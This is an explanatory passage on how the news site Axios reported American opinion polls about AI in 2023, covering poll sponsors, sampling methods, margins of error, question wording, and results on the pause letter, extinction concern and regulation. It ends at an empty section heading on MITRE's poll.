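# How Axios reported American opinion polls on AI in 2023

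## Axios, the surveys of 2023 and how to read them

Axios is an American news website founded in 2016 by Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz, all formerly of Politico, and bought by Cox Enterprises in 2022. In 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Axios reported on a series of surveys in which pollsters asked Americans whether artificial intelligence (AI) worried them, whether the government should regulate it and whether its developers should slow down. Axios paid for some of these surveys itself, and others came from organisations with a stake in the results.

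*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list last updated in January 2024, lists 45 surveys that AI Impacts considered high-quality, most of them from 2023. Axios readers therefore saw a selection of what pollsters had found, presented in an unusual format.

### The format and the newsletter

Most Axios articles have fewer than 300 words, in short paragraphs and bullets that often open with a bold label such as "Why it matters", "By the numbers" or "Yes, but". The company calls this style Smart Brevity. VandeHei (2025) argued in *Smart Brevity* that phones and social media have scattered people's attention so badly that grabbing it is "virtually impossible". Axios HQ, the software company that grew out of the site, gives an average reading time of 26 seconds in *Understanding Smart Brevity* and tells writers to "always" put what is new and why it matters first. A Columbia Journalism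 Review writer was less impressed in 2018, calling Axios a "bulleted list chimera of tech and journalism".

The order matters a good deal for a poll because a questionnaire produces dozens of percentages, and the top of an Axios story has room for one or two. At an ordinary reading speed, 26 seconds covers about a hundred words. On 11 September, Axios (2023) published a poll on AI and elections in which the first hundred words gave the headline result, its stated significance and one comparison between Trump and Biden supporters. Axios said such sentiments "may fuel more doubt and anger" around the 2024 election, a forecast that respondents' answers could not establish.

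Axios put qualifications further down in its stories. In three poll stories from August and September, it used the "Yes, but" label to add that people who want regulation may still distrust the regulators, that distrust of AI may be part of a wider distrust of institutions, and that younger adults are more enthusiastic about AI than older ones. It did not use the label in any of the three to raise doubts about the sample or the wording of a question.

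Many readers saw the polls in a newsletter. On 14 July Axios (2023) told subscribers to Login, its technology newsletter since 2017, that the newsletter would become Axios AI+ the following Monday. Ina Fried, the site's chief technology correspondent, wrote it with Ryan Heath, who reported the September election poll. The emailed version of his story, which Axios (2023) ran as the issue's "1 big thing", shared most of its text with the web article. But newsletter readers had to follow a link to find the interview dates, weighting and margin of error, which the web article gave at the end.

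Axios could also be careful about method. On 5 September Axios (2023) led AI+ with a survey of 213 computer science professors, and Heath explained at some length that an expert survey does not measure public opinion.

### How a poll reaches a news site

The simplest way for a poll to reach Axios is a public release. MITRE, a nonprofit that does security research, published *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* on 19 September 2023. Axios ran *Most U.S. adults don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks* the same day, quoting MITRE's prepared statement. Everyone receives the numbers at once, so rival reporters can catch mistakes, and the story costs the outlet very little. But a reporter working to a same-day deadline may simply adopt the sponsor's view of what is important. Sponsors that release polls publicly are also not always disinterested. Pew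 Research Center, which published *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023), describes itself as "nonadvocacy" and takes no policy positions, whereas MITRE's vice president used his statement to call for stronger regulation and more investment in AI assurance.

In an exclusive, a poll's sponsor gives its findings to one outlet first. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that launched in August 2023 and favours caution in deploying AI, gave its first poll to Axios, which published it as *Exclusive poll* (2023) on 9 August. The outlet gains a story no one else has, and the sponsor gains prominence. But no competitor has examined the questionnaire when the story appears, and the sponsor controls which numbers go out and when. AIPI wrote openly in its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About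 Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, that the field needed an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". It also held back its results on specific policies until 11 August, and a second release then presented more findings from the same interviews.

According to HuffPost's *5 Tips For Reading The Polls Like A Pro*, the Associated Press tells its reporters that interest groups may design polls to suit themselves and release them selectively, and that reporters should "usually" avoid such polls. That seems too strict for AIPI, which linked to its full questions and results so that anyone could check them. Still, readers need to know early who paid for a poll. Axios named the sponsor in its first sentence and described its leaning in the last. The word "exclusive" doesn't show that an outside group paid, because Axios also used it for its own survey with the Illinois Institute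 of Technology, in *Exclusive poll* (2021).

An outlet that commissions a poll chooses the questions and the timing, and can ask the same questions again later. Axios hired the polling company Morning Consult twice in 2023, and Axios's *Poll* (2023) compared the second survey with the first. Axios published the first survey two days before a Senate forum on AI and 29 days after the last interview. The risk is that a newsroom that has paid for a survey wants news from it, and no outsider checks the work between the questionnaire and the headline. According to the Associated Press stylebook, as relayed in the American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys*, the "mere existence of a poll" does not make it news, but that advice is harder to follow for an editor who has already paid the pollster.

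Readers need the same details about a poll however it reaches them. *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, lists them: the sponsor, the original source of the money, the exact wording of the questions, and anything respondents saw or heard beforehand that could influence their answers. In its AIPI story, Axios gave the sponsor, pollster, dates and sample size, but did not give the margin of error or quote any question in full.

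### Who answered, and what they could answer

A probability panel starts from a random draw. For its American Trends Panel, Pew Research Center picks home addresses at random and invites the people who live there, so nearly every adult has some chance of selection. Pew used this panel for *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. Monmouth University (2023) reached a probability sample by telephone. YouGov and Morning Consult use opt-in panels, which consist of volunteers recruited through sources such as advertisements and reward sites. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), the company's own AI survey from April, has the same sample size, weighting variables and stated margin of error as the two polls it later ran for Axios.

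Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* used one questionnaire with six online samples, about 30,000 people in all, and compared the answers with 28 official benchmarks on subjects such as voting and health. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error reached 11.2 points. Part of the error came from people who clicked "Yes" to almost anything.

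These benchmarks are facts about people's lives, and the errors may differ for opinions about AI, which can't be checked against official figures. Pew also runs a probability panel, so it has an interest in defending that method. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, dispute that random recruitment still signals accuracy, though they work for a company that sells both kinds of sample. A fair working rule is that an opt-in poll can support a claim about "a large majority" but not one that depends on a difference of four or five points. Axios told readers on 5 September that a poll looks at "a random sample" of adults, but the Morning Consult survey it published six days later did not meet that description.

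Pollsters of both kinds weight their data. Suppose women make up 51% of adults but 60% of a sample. The pollster counts each woman as 51/60, or 0.85, of a respondent and each man as 49/40, or about 1.23. Real schemes combine many traits. In YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), the weights ran from 0.162 to 6.507, so one person's answer could count forty times as much as another's. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster measures. If volunteers for online surveys are more at ease with technology than other people of the same age and education, the usual demographic weights leave that bias in place. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2023) tried to reduce this bias by also adjusting for people's propensity to be online.

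That poll covered registered voters, a group that excludes non-citizens and has a smaller share of young people than the adult population. AIPI also surveyed voters, while Morning Consult and MITRE surveyed all adults. Surveying voters makes sense for learning what politicians will hear about at elections, but Axios's headline on the AIPI poll referred to "Americans", a broader group.

The answer options in a poll matter as much as who is surveyed. Monmouth asked whether AI would do more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of both, and 46% took the middle answer. Its next two questions, on jobs and on quality of life, offered only "help" or "hurt", and just 5% and 6%, respectively, volunteered that it depends. The questions cover different subjects, so the comparison is imperfect, but such a wide gap suggests that many people with mixed feelings pick a side when they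 have to.

Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. Monmouth's interviewers asked about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack and about AI in nuclear power plants before they asked about a threat to the existence of the human race. Pollsters can partly correct for order effects. Monmouth rotated the items in its list of uses, and AP-NORC (2023) showed half its sample the answers to one set of questions in reverse order. Neither technique removes the effect of asking about one topic before another.

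### The margin of error

The margin of error measures how far chance alone would usually move a result. For a simple random sample of n people, at the customary 95% confidence level, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share giving an answer. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters quote that case, as the textbook chapter *Survey Sample Size and Weighting* also recommends for planning a survey. The formula then shrinks to 0.98/√n. For AIPI's 1,001 voters it gives 0.98/31.64, or 3.1 percentage points. For the 2,203 adults in each Axios–Morning Consult poll it gives 0.98/46.94, or 2.1 points, which Morning Consult rounds to 2.

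AIPI stated a margin of error of 3.3 points. The likely reason is weighting. When some people count for much more than others, a sample holds less information than its size suggests, which statisticians call the design effect. If the weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of s, a common approximation multiplies the simple margin by √(1 + s²). In YouGov's August survey of 1,000 people, s was 0.599, which raises the margin from 3.1 to 3.6, the figure YouGov published. The same formula reproduces the 2.7 points in YouGov's *AI and Jobs* (2023), a survey of 2,000 people. YouGov also conducted AIPI's poll, and according to eMarketer's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), it weighted that sample by age, education, past vote and other traits. An unweighted random sample of about 880 people would also have a margin of 3.3 points.

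A pollster's stated margin of error can be larger because it accounts for more of the uncertainty. Monmouth reported a margin of 5.7 points for 805 people, compared with 3.5 under the simple formula, because it adjusted for the design effect. Morning Consult reported its margin only as a whole number, 2, which is too coarse to show whether it made a similar adjustment.

Subgroups have wider margins of error than the full sample. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a margin of 8 points for a group of 160 people, so any story that splits answers by generation or party calls for caution. Comparing two polls also adds uncertainty. If each poll has a random sample of 2,203 people, a change in one answer needs to exceed about 3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

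A sampling margin of error assumes random selection, which opt-in panels lack. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the pollsters' association calling such a margin "misleading" for an opt-in survey. Even for a random sample, the margin covers only errors due to chance. A loaded question adds an error of unknown size, so AAPOR (2023) holds that no poll has a measurable overall margin of error.

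### The surveys and events of 2023

The table sets the main surveys of 2023 alongside three events from that year: the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction, and President Biden's executive order on AI. Axios covered the letter on 29 March in *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) and the next day in *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Three of the surveys predate the letter: Monmouth's January poll, MITRE's (2023) first poll, released in February, and the survey that Pew released on 15 February. The table ends with the AI Policy Institute's poll on the executive order, reported in its *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*.

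Single survey dates come from AI Impacts, which generally lists the last day of interviews. An empty final cell means no Axios article on the survey is known, and a dash marks an event.

| Interviews or event | Sponsor (pollster) | Sample | Axios report on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7 November 2022 | MITRE (Harris Poll) | 2,050 adults | |
| 26–30 January | Monmouth University | 805 adults | |
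| Released 15 February | Pew (Kennedy and colleagues) | US adults | |
| Late March | Event: pause letter | – | – |
| 3 April | YouGov | 20,810 respondents | |
| 3–6 April | Morning Consult | 2,203 adults | |
| 14 April | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 respondents | |
| 24 April | Fox News | 1,004 registered voters | |
| 15 May | Reuters/Ipsos | 4,415 respondents | |
| 30 May | Event: extinction statement | – | – |
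| 3 June | Rethink Priorities | 2,407 respondents | |
| 14 July–6 August | Axios, Syracuse University (Generation Lab) | 213 computer science professors | 5 September |
| 18–21 July | AI Policy Institute (YouGov) | 1,001 voters | 9 August |
| 19–20 July | Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll | 2,068 registered voters | |
| 20–28 July | YouGov | 2,000 adult citizens | |
| July | MITRE (Harris Poll) | 2,063 adults | 19 September |
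| 31 July–6 August | Pew Research Center | 11,201 adults | |
| 10–13 August | Axios (Morning Consult) | 2,203 adults | 11 September |
| 14–20 August | YouGov | 1,000 adult citizens | |
| 6 September | AIPI (YouGov Blue) | 1,118 voters | |
| 19–23 October | University of Chicago and AP-NORC | 1,017 adults | |
| 27–29 October | Axios (Morning Consult) | 2,203 adults | 7 November |
| 30 October | Event: Biden's executive order | – | – |
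| Autumn, days not known | AI Policy Institute | US voters | |

The empty cells are weak evidence that Axios did not cover a poll. The record includes only the articles and newsletter issues that a search can still find, and AI+ also had a "Training data" column of one-line items, which could mention a poll without giving it a headline. For example, no article on Pew's August survey is known, but Axios may have published one.

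## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the first polls

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, used its March letter to ask AI labs for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Axios covered the letter as a dispute within the technology industry.

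### Two articles on the letter

On 29 March Axios named the best-known of the letter's more than 1,000 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. It reprinted the letter's questions about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control. The headline referred to a call "to pause AI development", which was broader than the letter's request. Further down, the article quoted the signatories' clarification that they did not want a pause "on AI development in general". Pollsters later also blurred the distinction between a general pause and the narrower one the letter requested.

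The next day, Axios sorted the reactions into camps. It described "longtermist" critics such as Musk, who fear that an AI could acquire the goal of destroying humanity and the power to do it. It contrasted them with critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, who think these warnings exaggerate what language models can do and distract from the bias and misinformation the models already produce. Others opposed a pause because they wanted AI to advance. Daniel Castro, of an industry-funded think tank, warned that China would gain an advantage, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng called a government moratorium "awful innovation policy". Axios also quoted two speakers from its own conference that week. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, complained that the letter contained no literal proposals, and Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, doubted that there was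 "a single plug" to pull.

This was a fair account of how experts disagreed, and Axios led its Login newsletter with it. But everyone quoted was an executive, an official, an academic or a think-tank director, and neither article cites public opinion.

Both articles end with a "thought bubble", the site's label for its journalists' own views. On 29 March Peter Allen Clark wrote that an appeal to policymakers would probably "land on deaf ears". The next day's version was firmer. It called restraint by the industry "extremely unlikely" because of competition for investment, and government action "equally unlikely" because of gridlock in Washington. As Axios had expected, the leading labs did not pause and Congress imposed no moratorium. In June 2024 Axios predicted that a newer open letter would be "as ineffectual as the last one".

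Still, whether politicians act depends partly on what voters want, which Axios did not report. There was little polling on the pause itself, because YouGov did not ask about it until 3 April, but there was already a Monmouth University poll on regulation.

### Monmouth's poll and its awkward twin

In a telephone poll published in February, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. Respondents favoured the idea by 55% to 41%. Support was 76% among under-35s and just under half among older adults, and 70% among Democrats and 36% among Republicans. The margin of error was 5.7 points, so the majority could be due to chance, though the 14-point lead probably isn't.

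In Monmouth's poll, only 9% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm than good and 46% expected equal amounts. When a different pollster asked the same question in 1987, 20% expected more good and 39% expected more harm. The share expecting more good had therefore fallen by 11 points, while the share expecting more harm had risen by 2.

In April Rethink Priorities, a research group, put similar questions to 2,444 adults and got much more optimistic answers. 48% expected more good than harm, 31% expected more harm and 19% expected an even balance. It also found much more support for an FDA-like regulator, with 70% in favour and 21% opposed. The group recruited respondents through Prolific, an online pool of survey takers, and used a statistical model to project their answers onto the adult population. According to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on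 AI, September 2023* (2023), Rethink Priorities may have an agenda, but an organisation inclined towards caution would be unlikely to want to find that Americans were optimistic.

Wording probably explains part of the 39-point gap. Monmouth kept a question that began "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", which allowed comparison with earlier decades but sounded odd when 60% of respondents had heard of products like ChatGPT. Just before asking it, interviewers described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", a phrase that Rethink Priorities suspected made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly towards good did not have to choose between "more good than harm" and equal amounts of each. The samples differed too, and nobody has separated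 these causes. Monmouth's 9% is therefore weak evidence that hardly any Americans expected AI to be beneficial.

### Support for a pause

On 3 April YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the letter. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause on "certain large-scale AI systems", citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". A pause was supported by 69%, including 41% who supported it strongly, while 13% were opposed and 18% were unsure.

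One objection to the first survey is that YouGov gave respondents only one side of the argument, with a thousand experts behind it, and the huge sample doesn't correct for that. YouGov responded to the criticism with a second survey from 7 to 11 April, which randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. One gave no arguments, another repeated the original wording, and the third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and endangered research with "enormous social and economic benefits". Those last words match Castro's statement, which Axios had quoted on 30 March.

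The table compares these results with two later ones. Its last column leaves out people who were neutral or unsure, because pollsters differed in how they offered those answers.

| Pollster and date | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Signatories' fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% | 72% |
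| YouGov, 7–11 April | Signatories' fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Signatories' fears and critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Technology leaders' views on both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, 18–21 July | A "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 66% |

YouGov's experiment was too small to support much confidence in its conclusion that wording "seems to have little effect". If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 333 people and a margin of error of at least 5.4 points. Two groups would then have to differ by more than 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of four or five points.

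Support fell from 69% to 61% on identical wording within about a week. That drop is twice the largest gap between the three versions, and more than chance would usually produce. In the first survey, people had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence. In the second, they had already considered nine ways humanity might end, which might be expected to make them more cautious about AI, yet support fell. The second survey also covered citizens only, and the letter was no longer fresh news. Whatever the reason, the setting of the question mattered at least as much as the missing counterargument.

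Rethink Priorities used a more balanced wording than YouGov's balanced version, which had set a thousand technology leaders against unnamed "critics". It wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed and gave the view of "other technology leaders" who disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might explain its lower support, but it also counted 20% of people as neutral, an answer that does not appear in YouGov's results. A neutral option would draw people away from both sides, yet opposition was higher than in any of YouGov's versions, so the framing or the sample must also have affected the results.

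The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) asked only voters, and its question was about a legally enforced pause on "advanced" research with no six-month limit. That is a stronger measure than a pause that labs adopt voluntarily. AIPI reported that Republicans supported it by two to one. The compulsory pause received about as much support as Rethink Priorities' version, but because the polls used different samples and questions, this does not show that Americans are indifferent to compulsion.

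The treatment of undecided people can affect a headline number more than any of these changes. AI Impacts lists another YouGov result in which 58% strongly and 22% somewhat supported a six-month pause and 19% opposed it, leaving almost no one unsure. Dropping the unsure from the 3 April survey similarly raises support from 69% to 84%.

Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one even in the least favourable version. "Most Americans support a pause" is therefore a reasonable summary of the YouGov polls, while "about half, with a quarter opposed" is safer for all the polls. The "seven in ten" figure comes from one question asked on one day. None of the questions in the table described the letter's request, a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and "some kinds of AI development" could mean many things. Rethink Priorities itself worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions",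 answers people make up on the spot about a subject they have not considered before.

### One bullet for the extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Unlike the March letter, the statement did not ask for a pause. Meyer (2023) quoted it in full in the second paragraph of *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

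Axios gave the extinction statement one bullet in Ryan Heath's "Zero chance for global AI regulation", the lead story in that morning's Login. The bullet quoted the statement, credited The New York Times for the news and noted that the release was due later that day. The two March articles had covered the pause letter's critics and supporters at length. Heath's story was instead about whether governments would ever agree on rules, and the people it quoted on that question came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and a software trade association. Heath challenged them by pointing out that Altman had recently floated leaving the EU market over its planned rules, then backtracked.

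His forecast resembled the ones from March. He wrote that international regulation would "likely" need a catastrophe first, a weaker claim than the headline's "zero chance". He also contrasted a runaway super-AI with "less science-fictional but more likely harms", such as cyberattacks and scams. When Axios asked AI experts that spring, after Hinton left Google, which disasters they thought most plausible, they also put cyberattacks first and scams second.

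The next morning Axios led Login with the chipmaker Nvidia's trillion-dollar valuation, and on 2 June with Apple's new headset. Neither issue mentions the statement, and no separate Axios article on it is known. The 30 May story cites no poll, although by then pollsters had asked Americans about regulation and extinction.

On 24 May, Axios told newsletter readers that 75% of adults were concerned about deepfakes and other AI-generated content, according to its annual survey of company reputations with Harris. A week earlier, Axios had opened with a Senate hearing at which AI executives asked for regulation. Reuters used the same hearing to introduce its poll in *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans*, published that day. Searches found no Axios report on the Monmouth, YouGov, Reuters/Ipsos or Rethink Priorities polls.

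### How worried people were about extinction

YouGov (2023) also asked in its 3 April survey how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. The question came straight after the one about the pause, which mentioned "profound risks", so critics could reasonably suspect that YouGov had alarmed people before asking it.

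In the follow-up, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, dropped the question about AI surpassing human intelligence, and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. People could also answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and 10% did. YouGov still found 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same 46% total as before. This is strong evidence that the earlier questions had not produced that level of concern, but it does not support the 69% figure for a pause, which fell in the follow-up.

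On the longer list, two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons and two-thirds about world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI (46%), while 25% were concerned about an alien invasion. When YouGov asked about the end of humanity from any cause, before listing any, only 43% were concerned. That is illogical, since AI is one of the possible causes, and YouGov took it as a sign that naming a specific cause raises concern.

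How concern varied with age is less clear. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, against 30% of those 65 and older. Monmouth had found 55% of all adults at least somewhat worried about a threat to the human race, up from 44% in 2015, and wrote that such concern "decreases with age". But the figures Monmouth gave in the same sentence rise with age, from 46% of under-35s to 61% of those 55 and over. Either the description or the order of the figures must be wrong.

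The highest figure, 61%, came from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults conducted from 9 to 15 May. Another 22% disagreed, and 17% were unsure. Among Trump voters 70% agreed, compared with 60% of Biden voters. In the text of its story, Reuters reported that the 61% believed AI "poses risks to humanity" and also that they believed it "could threaten civilisation". Reuters went further in the headline, reporting that they believed AI threatens humanity's future. These are three different claims, and the story does not quote the question. Someone who thinks a disaster is possible but very unlikely could agree that AI poses risks. Reuters invited the Future of Life Institute to comment, and its US policy director, Landon Klein, welcomed public opinion "consistent with the need to take action".

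Three days after the extinction statement came out, Rethink Priorities began showing its text to 2,407 adults. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. But the statement contains no policy proposals or trade-offs, and Rethink Priorities warned that agreement might not carry over to specific measures. Respondents could also agree that AI should be a priority "alongside" nuclear war without ranking the two equally. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

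The June poll also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, pulled up by a minority who gave very high answers. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would choose exactly zero. AI Impacts argues that even 15% must overstate what people believe, because they consider several other threats more serious.

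People did not worry much about extinction from day to day either. Rethink Priorities estimated in April that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and in June that 68% did. These figures help explain why, in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described extinction as having "suddenly become a gut-level question" for millions of ordinary people. Nearly half of Americans had already said in April 2023 that the possibility concerned them, but they were answering a YouGov question rather than raising the subject themselves.

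## Polls by outside sponsors: AIPI, MITRE-Harris and Pew

On 9 August 2023 Axios devoted a story to American opinion on AI risk, headlined "Exclusive poll: Americans distrust AI giants". The survey was the first from the think tank AIPI, for which YouGov questioned 1,001 voters in July. Six weeks later Axios covered a poll that MITRE commissioned from Harris. In both stories Axios copied the sponsors' numbers correctly but drew conclusions that respondents' answers did not fully support.

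### AIPI's first poll

Axios reported that 62% of the voters were somewhat or mostly concerned about AI and 21% were excited. It also reported that 72% wanted to slow AI's development and 8% to speed it up, that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate it, and that 56% supported a federal agency for AI and 14% opposed one. Axios left out the people who took neither side. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, a report on the same poll, added that 16% were "totally neutral" about AI and 30% were unsure about the agency. On the agency, the main policy question, more than twice as many voters were unsure as were opposed, so Axios's phrase "strong support for new federal regulation" was too strong.

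Other pollsters also found more support than opposition. AI Impacts lists a March poll in which 50% called an FDA-like agency a good idea and 23% a bad one. It also lists two polls by Data for Progress, in March and September, in which 62% of likely voters backed a dedicated AI agency and 27% opposed it. The 56% support in AIPI's poll is consistent with these results. The 14% opposition is unusually low, probably because so many of the voters AIPI polled said they were unsure.

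Axios used the 82% figure to show that voters preferred federal regulation to self-regulation, but AIPI had asked whether people agreed that executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". Another AIPI question would have supported Axios's claim directly. It made voters choose between the two kinds of regulation, and 57% picked government and 18% industry. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. This can't explain all the distrust, since Ipsos found in June that 83% did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly. But in late July Ipsos tested a statement favourable to the companies, that they would keep the voluntary commitments they had just made to the White House, and 48% agreed while 42% disagreed.

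Axios also reported that 86% "believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event". The AI Policy Institute gave 83% in the opening sentence of its release and 86% in the findings below, and Axios used the correct figure. According to AI Impacts, 28% thought such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, a total of 86%, while 7% thought it not at all likely. The scale was unbalanced, with three degrees of "likely" and only one negative answer, so a voter who considered a catastrophe possible but improbable had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". Only 53% chose one of the two stronger answers.

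AIPI used a similar scale to ask about the threat to "the existence of the human race", and 43% were extremely or very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. AIPI and Axios both reported everyone who was at least somewhat concerned, about three in four, as believing AI could eventually pose such a threat. In April YouGov had found 46% concerned about extinction by AI. AIPI's scale had no mild "no", which probably explains part of the 30-point difference.

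One item allows a better comparison, because three surveys that summer used the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction word for word. AIPI found that 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. Rethink Priorities had found 59% and 26%, and YouGov found 55% and 18% in a June survey. AIPI polled only voters and chose the questions that came before this one, so nobody can say how much of the extra 11 to 15 points comes from the sponsor's design. The gap is still a good reason to adjust AIPI's other results down slightly before applying them to all adults.

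### How far the parties agreed

Axios wrote that the poll mattered because "policy consensus is rare in today's polarized electorate." Democrats and Republicans were similarly concerned about a threat to humanity (75% and 78%), but the evidence that they agreed on regulation is weaker. Axios wrote in its first sentence that majorities "from both parties" supported federal regulation, while AIPI's release reported that Republicans supported the agency two to one. That is a majority only if fewer than a quarter of Republicans were unsure, and 30% of all voters were unsure. Two days later, AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* reported that 58% of voters wanted thorough federal regulation, "including a plurality of Republicans", which normally means less than half. In Monmouth's January poll, support for an agency had been 34 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

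Axios also called the poll "an example of slowly eroding trust in tech companies", but a sponsor's first survey can't show erosion because there is no earlier one to compare it with. Later in the article, Axios cited the public relations firm Edelman for the decline and added that Americans still had a net positive view of technology.

For international context, Axios cited a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation necessary. Axios did not give the American figure, so readers could not tell whether Americans were keener on regulation than others. More usefully, it added the caveat that 49% of Americans in the study were confident their government could regulate AI, against 86% in China and 70% in India. Ipsos had found even less trust in June, when 27% of Americans trusted the federal government to regulate AI and 72% did not. Many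 people who told AIPI they wanted a federal agency may therefore have seen it as the less bad option.

Axios left AIPI's preference for caution to the last sentence and did not mention that the institute called AI "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics" in its release. AI's low salience matters in a story about consensus, because politicians can safely ignore an opinion that voters hold but rarely think about.

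Axios correspondent Ryan Heath was more guarded when he discussed the summer's polls on public radio five days later. In Marketplace's *How do Americans feel about AI?* (2023), he called the agreement between Democrats and Republicans "really unusual" but added an "asterisk" that regulation is easy to support in theory, and the parties might rediscover their differences once they saw draft rules. This caveat is better than any in the August story because it concerns what the answers mean. Asked whether opinion had shifted since the year before, Heath said there had been no "massive shift". That matched the latest figures Pew Research Center had published, but Pew had just finished a new round of interviews, and its results were different.

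### Slowing down, speeding up or carrying on

The 72% to 8% result on slowing AI is hard to trace. AI Impacts lists two versions of the question. In one, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. In the other, 72% wanted to slow development and deployment and 12% wanted to quicken them. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gave 82% and 8%. AIPI's release, which Axios followed, paired 72% with 8% and may have combined figures from the two versions. If so, the error matters little, because large majorities favored a slow approach in both.

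In a third question, AIPI asked the same voters whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 62% agreed while 26% disagreed. That was three times the share who had opposed going "slowly and deliberately", a phrase that appeals even to people who like the present pace. Only about half supported a legally enforced pause.

AIPI's two slower-or-faster questions, as AI Impacts lists them, offered no answer for people who thought the pace was about right. Three other surveys offered one. Public First (2023) polled 2,052 US adults online in March, and AI Impacts reports its results on speed. The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes as nationally representative, asked about the pace of development in 2023. In January 2024, the polling company Verasight gave people arguments for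 both sides and let them choose neither, according to its report *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*.

| Survey | Slower, or "too fast" now | Middle answer | Faster, or "too slow" now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI/YouGov, July 2023 | 72% | Not offered | 12% |
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% (same pace) | 11% |
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% (pace is fine) | 2.5% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | 47% | 29% (neither side) | 24% |

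In every survey more people leaned towards slower than towards faster, by margins from two to one up to about twenty to one. But a majority chose slower only where the survey offered no middle answer. If everyone in Public First's middle group had joined those who wanted to slow down, the total would have been 72%, the same as AIPI's. The match is partly luck, since Public First finished its interviews before the pause letter became news and support for slowing may have grown by July. Still, people content with the present speed would plausibly choose "slower" when the only alternative was "faster".

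The surveys also measured somewhat different things. AIMS respondents judged the current pace, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it. AIMS also found that 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was worded in terms of opposition. The two shares add up to 108%, so some of the support must come from people's tendency to agree with survey statements. The safest reading of AIPI's result is that far more Americans wanted AI slowed than sped up. Axios's statement that 72% "prefer slowing down the development of AI" leaves out the large group with no complaint about the speed.

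### MITRE's poll and a headline about benefits

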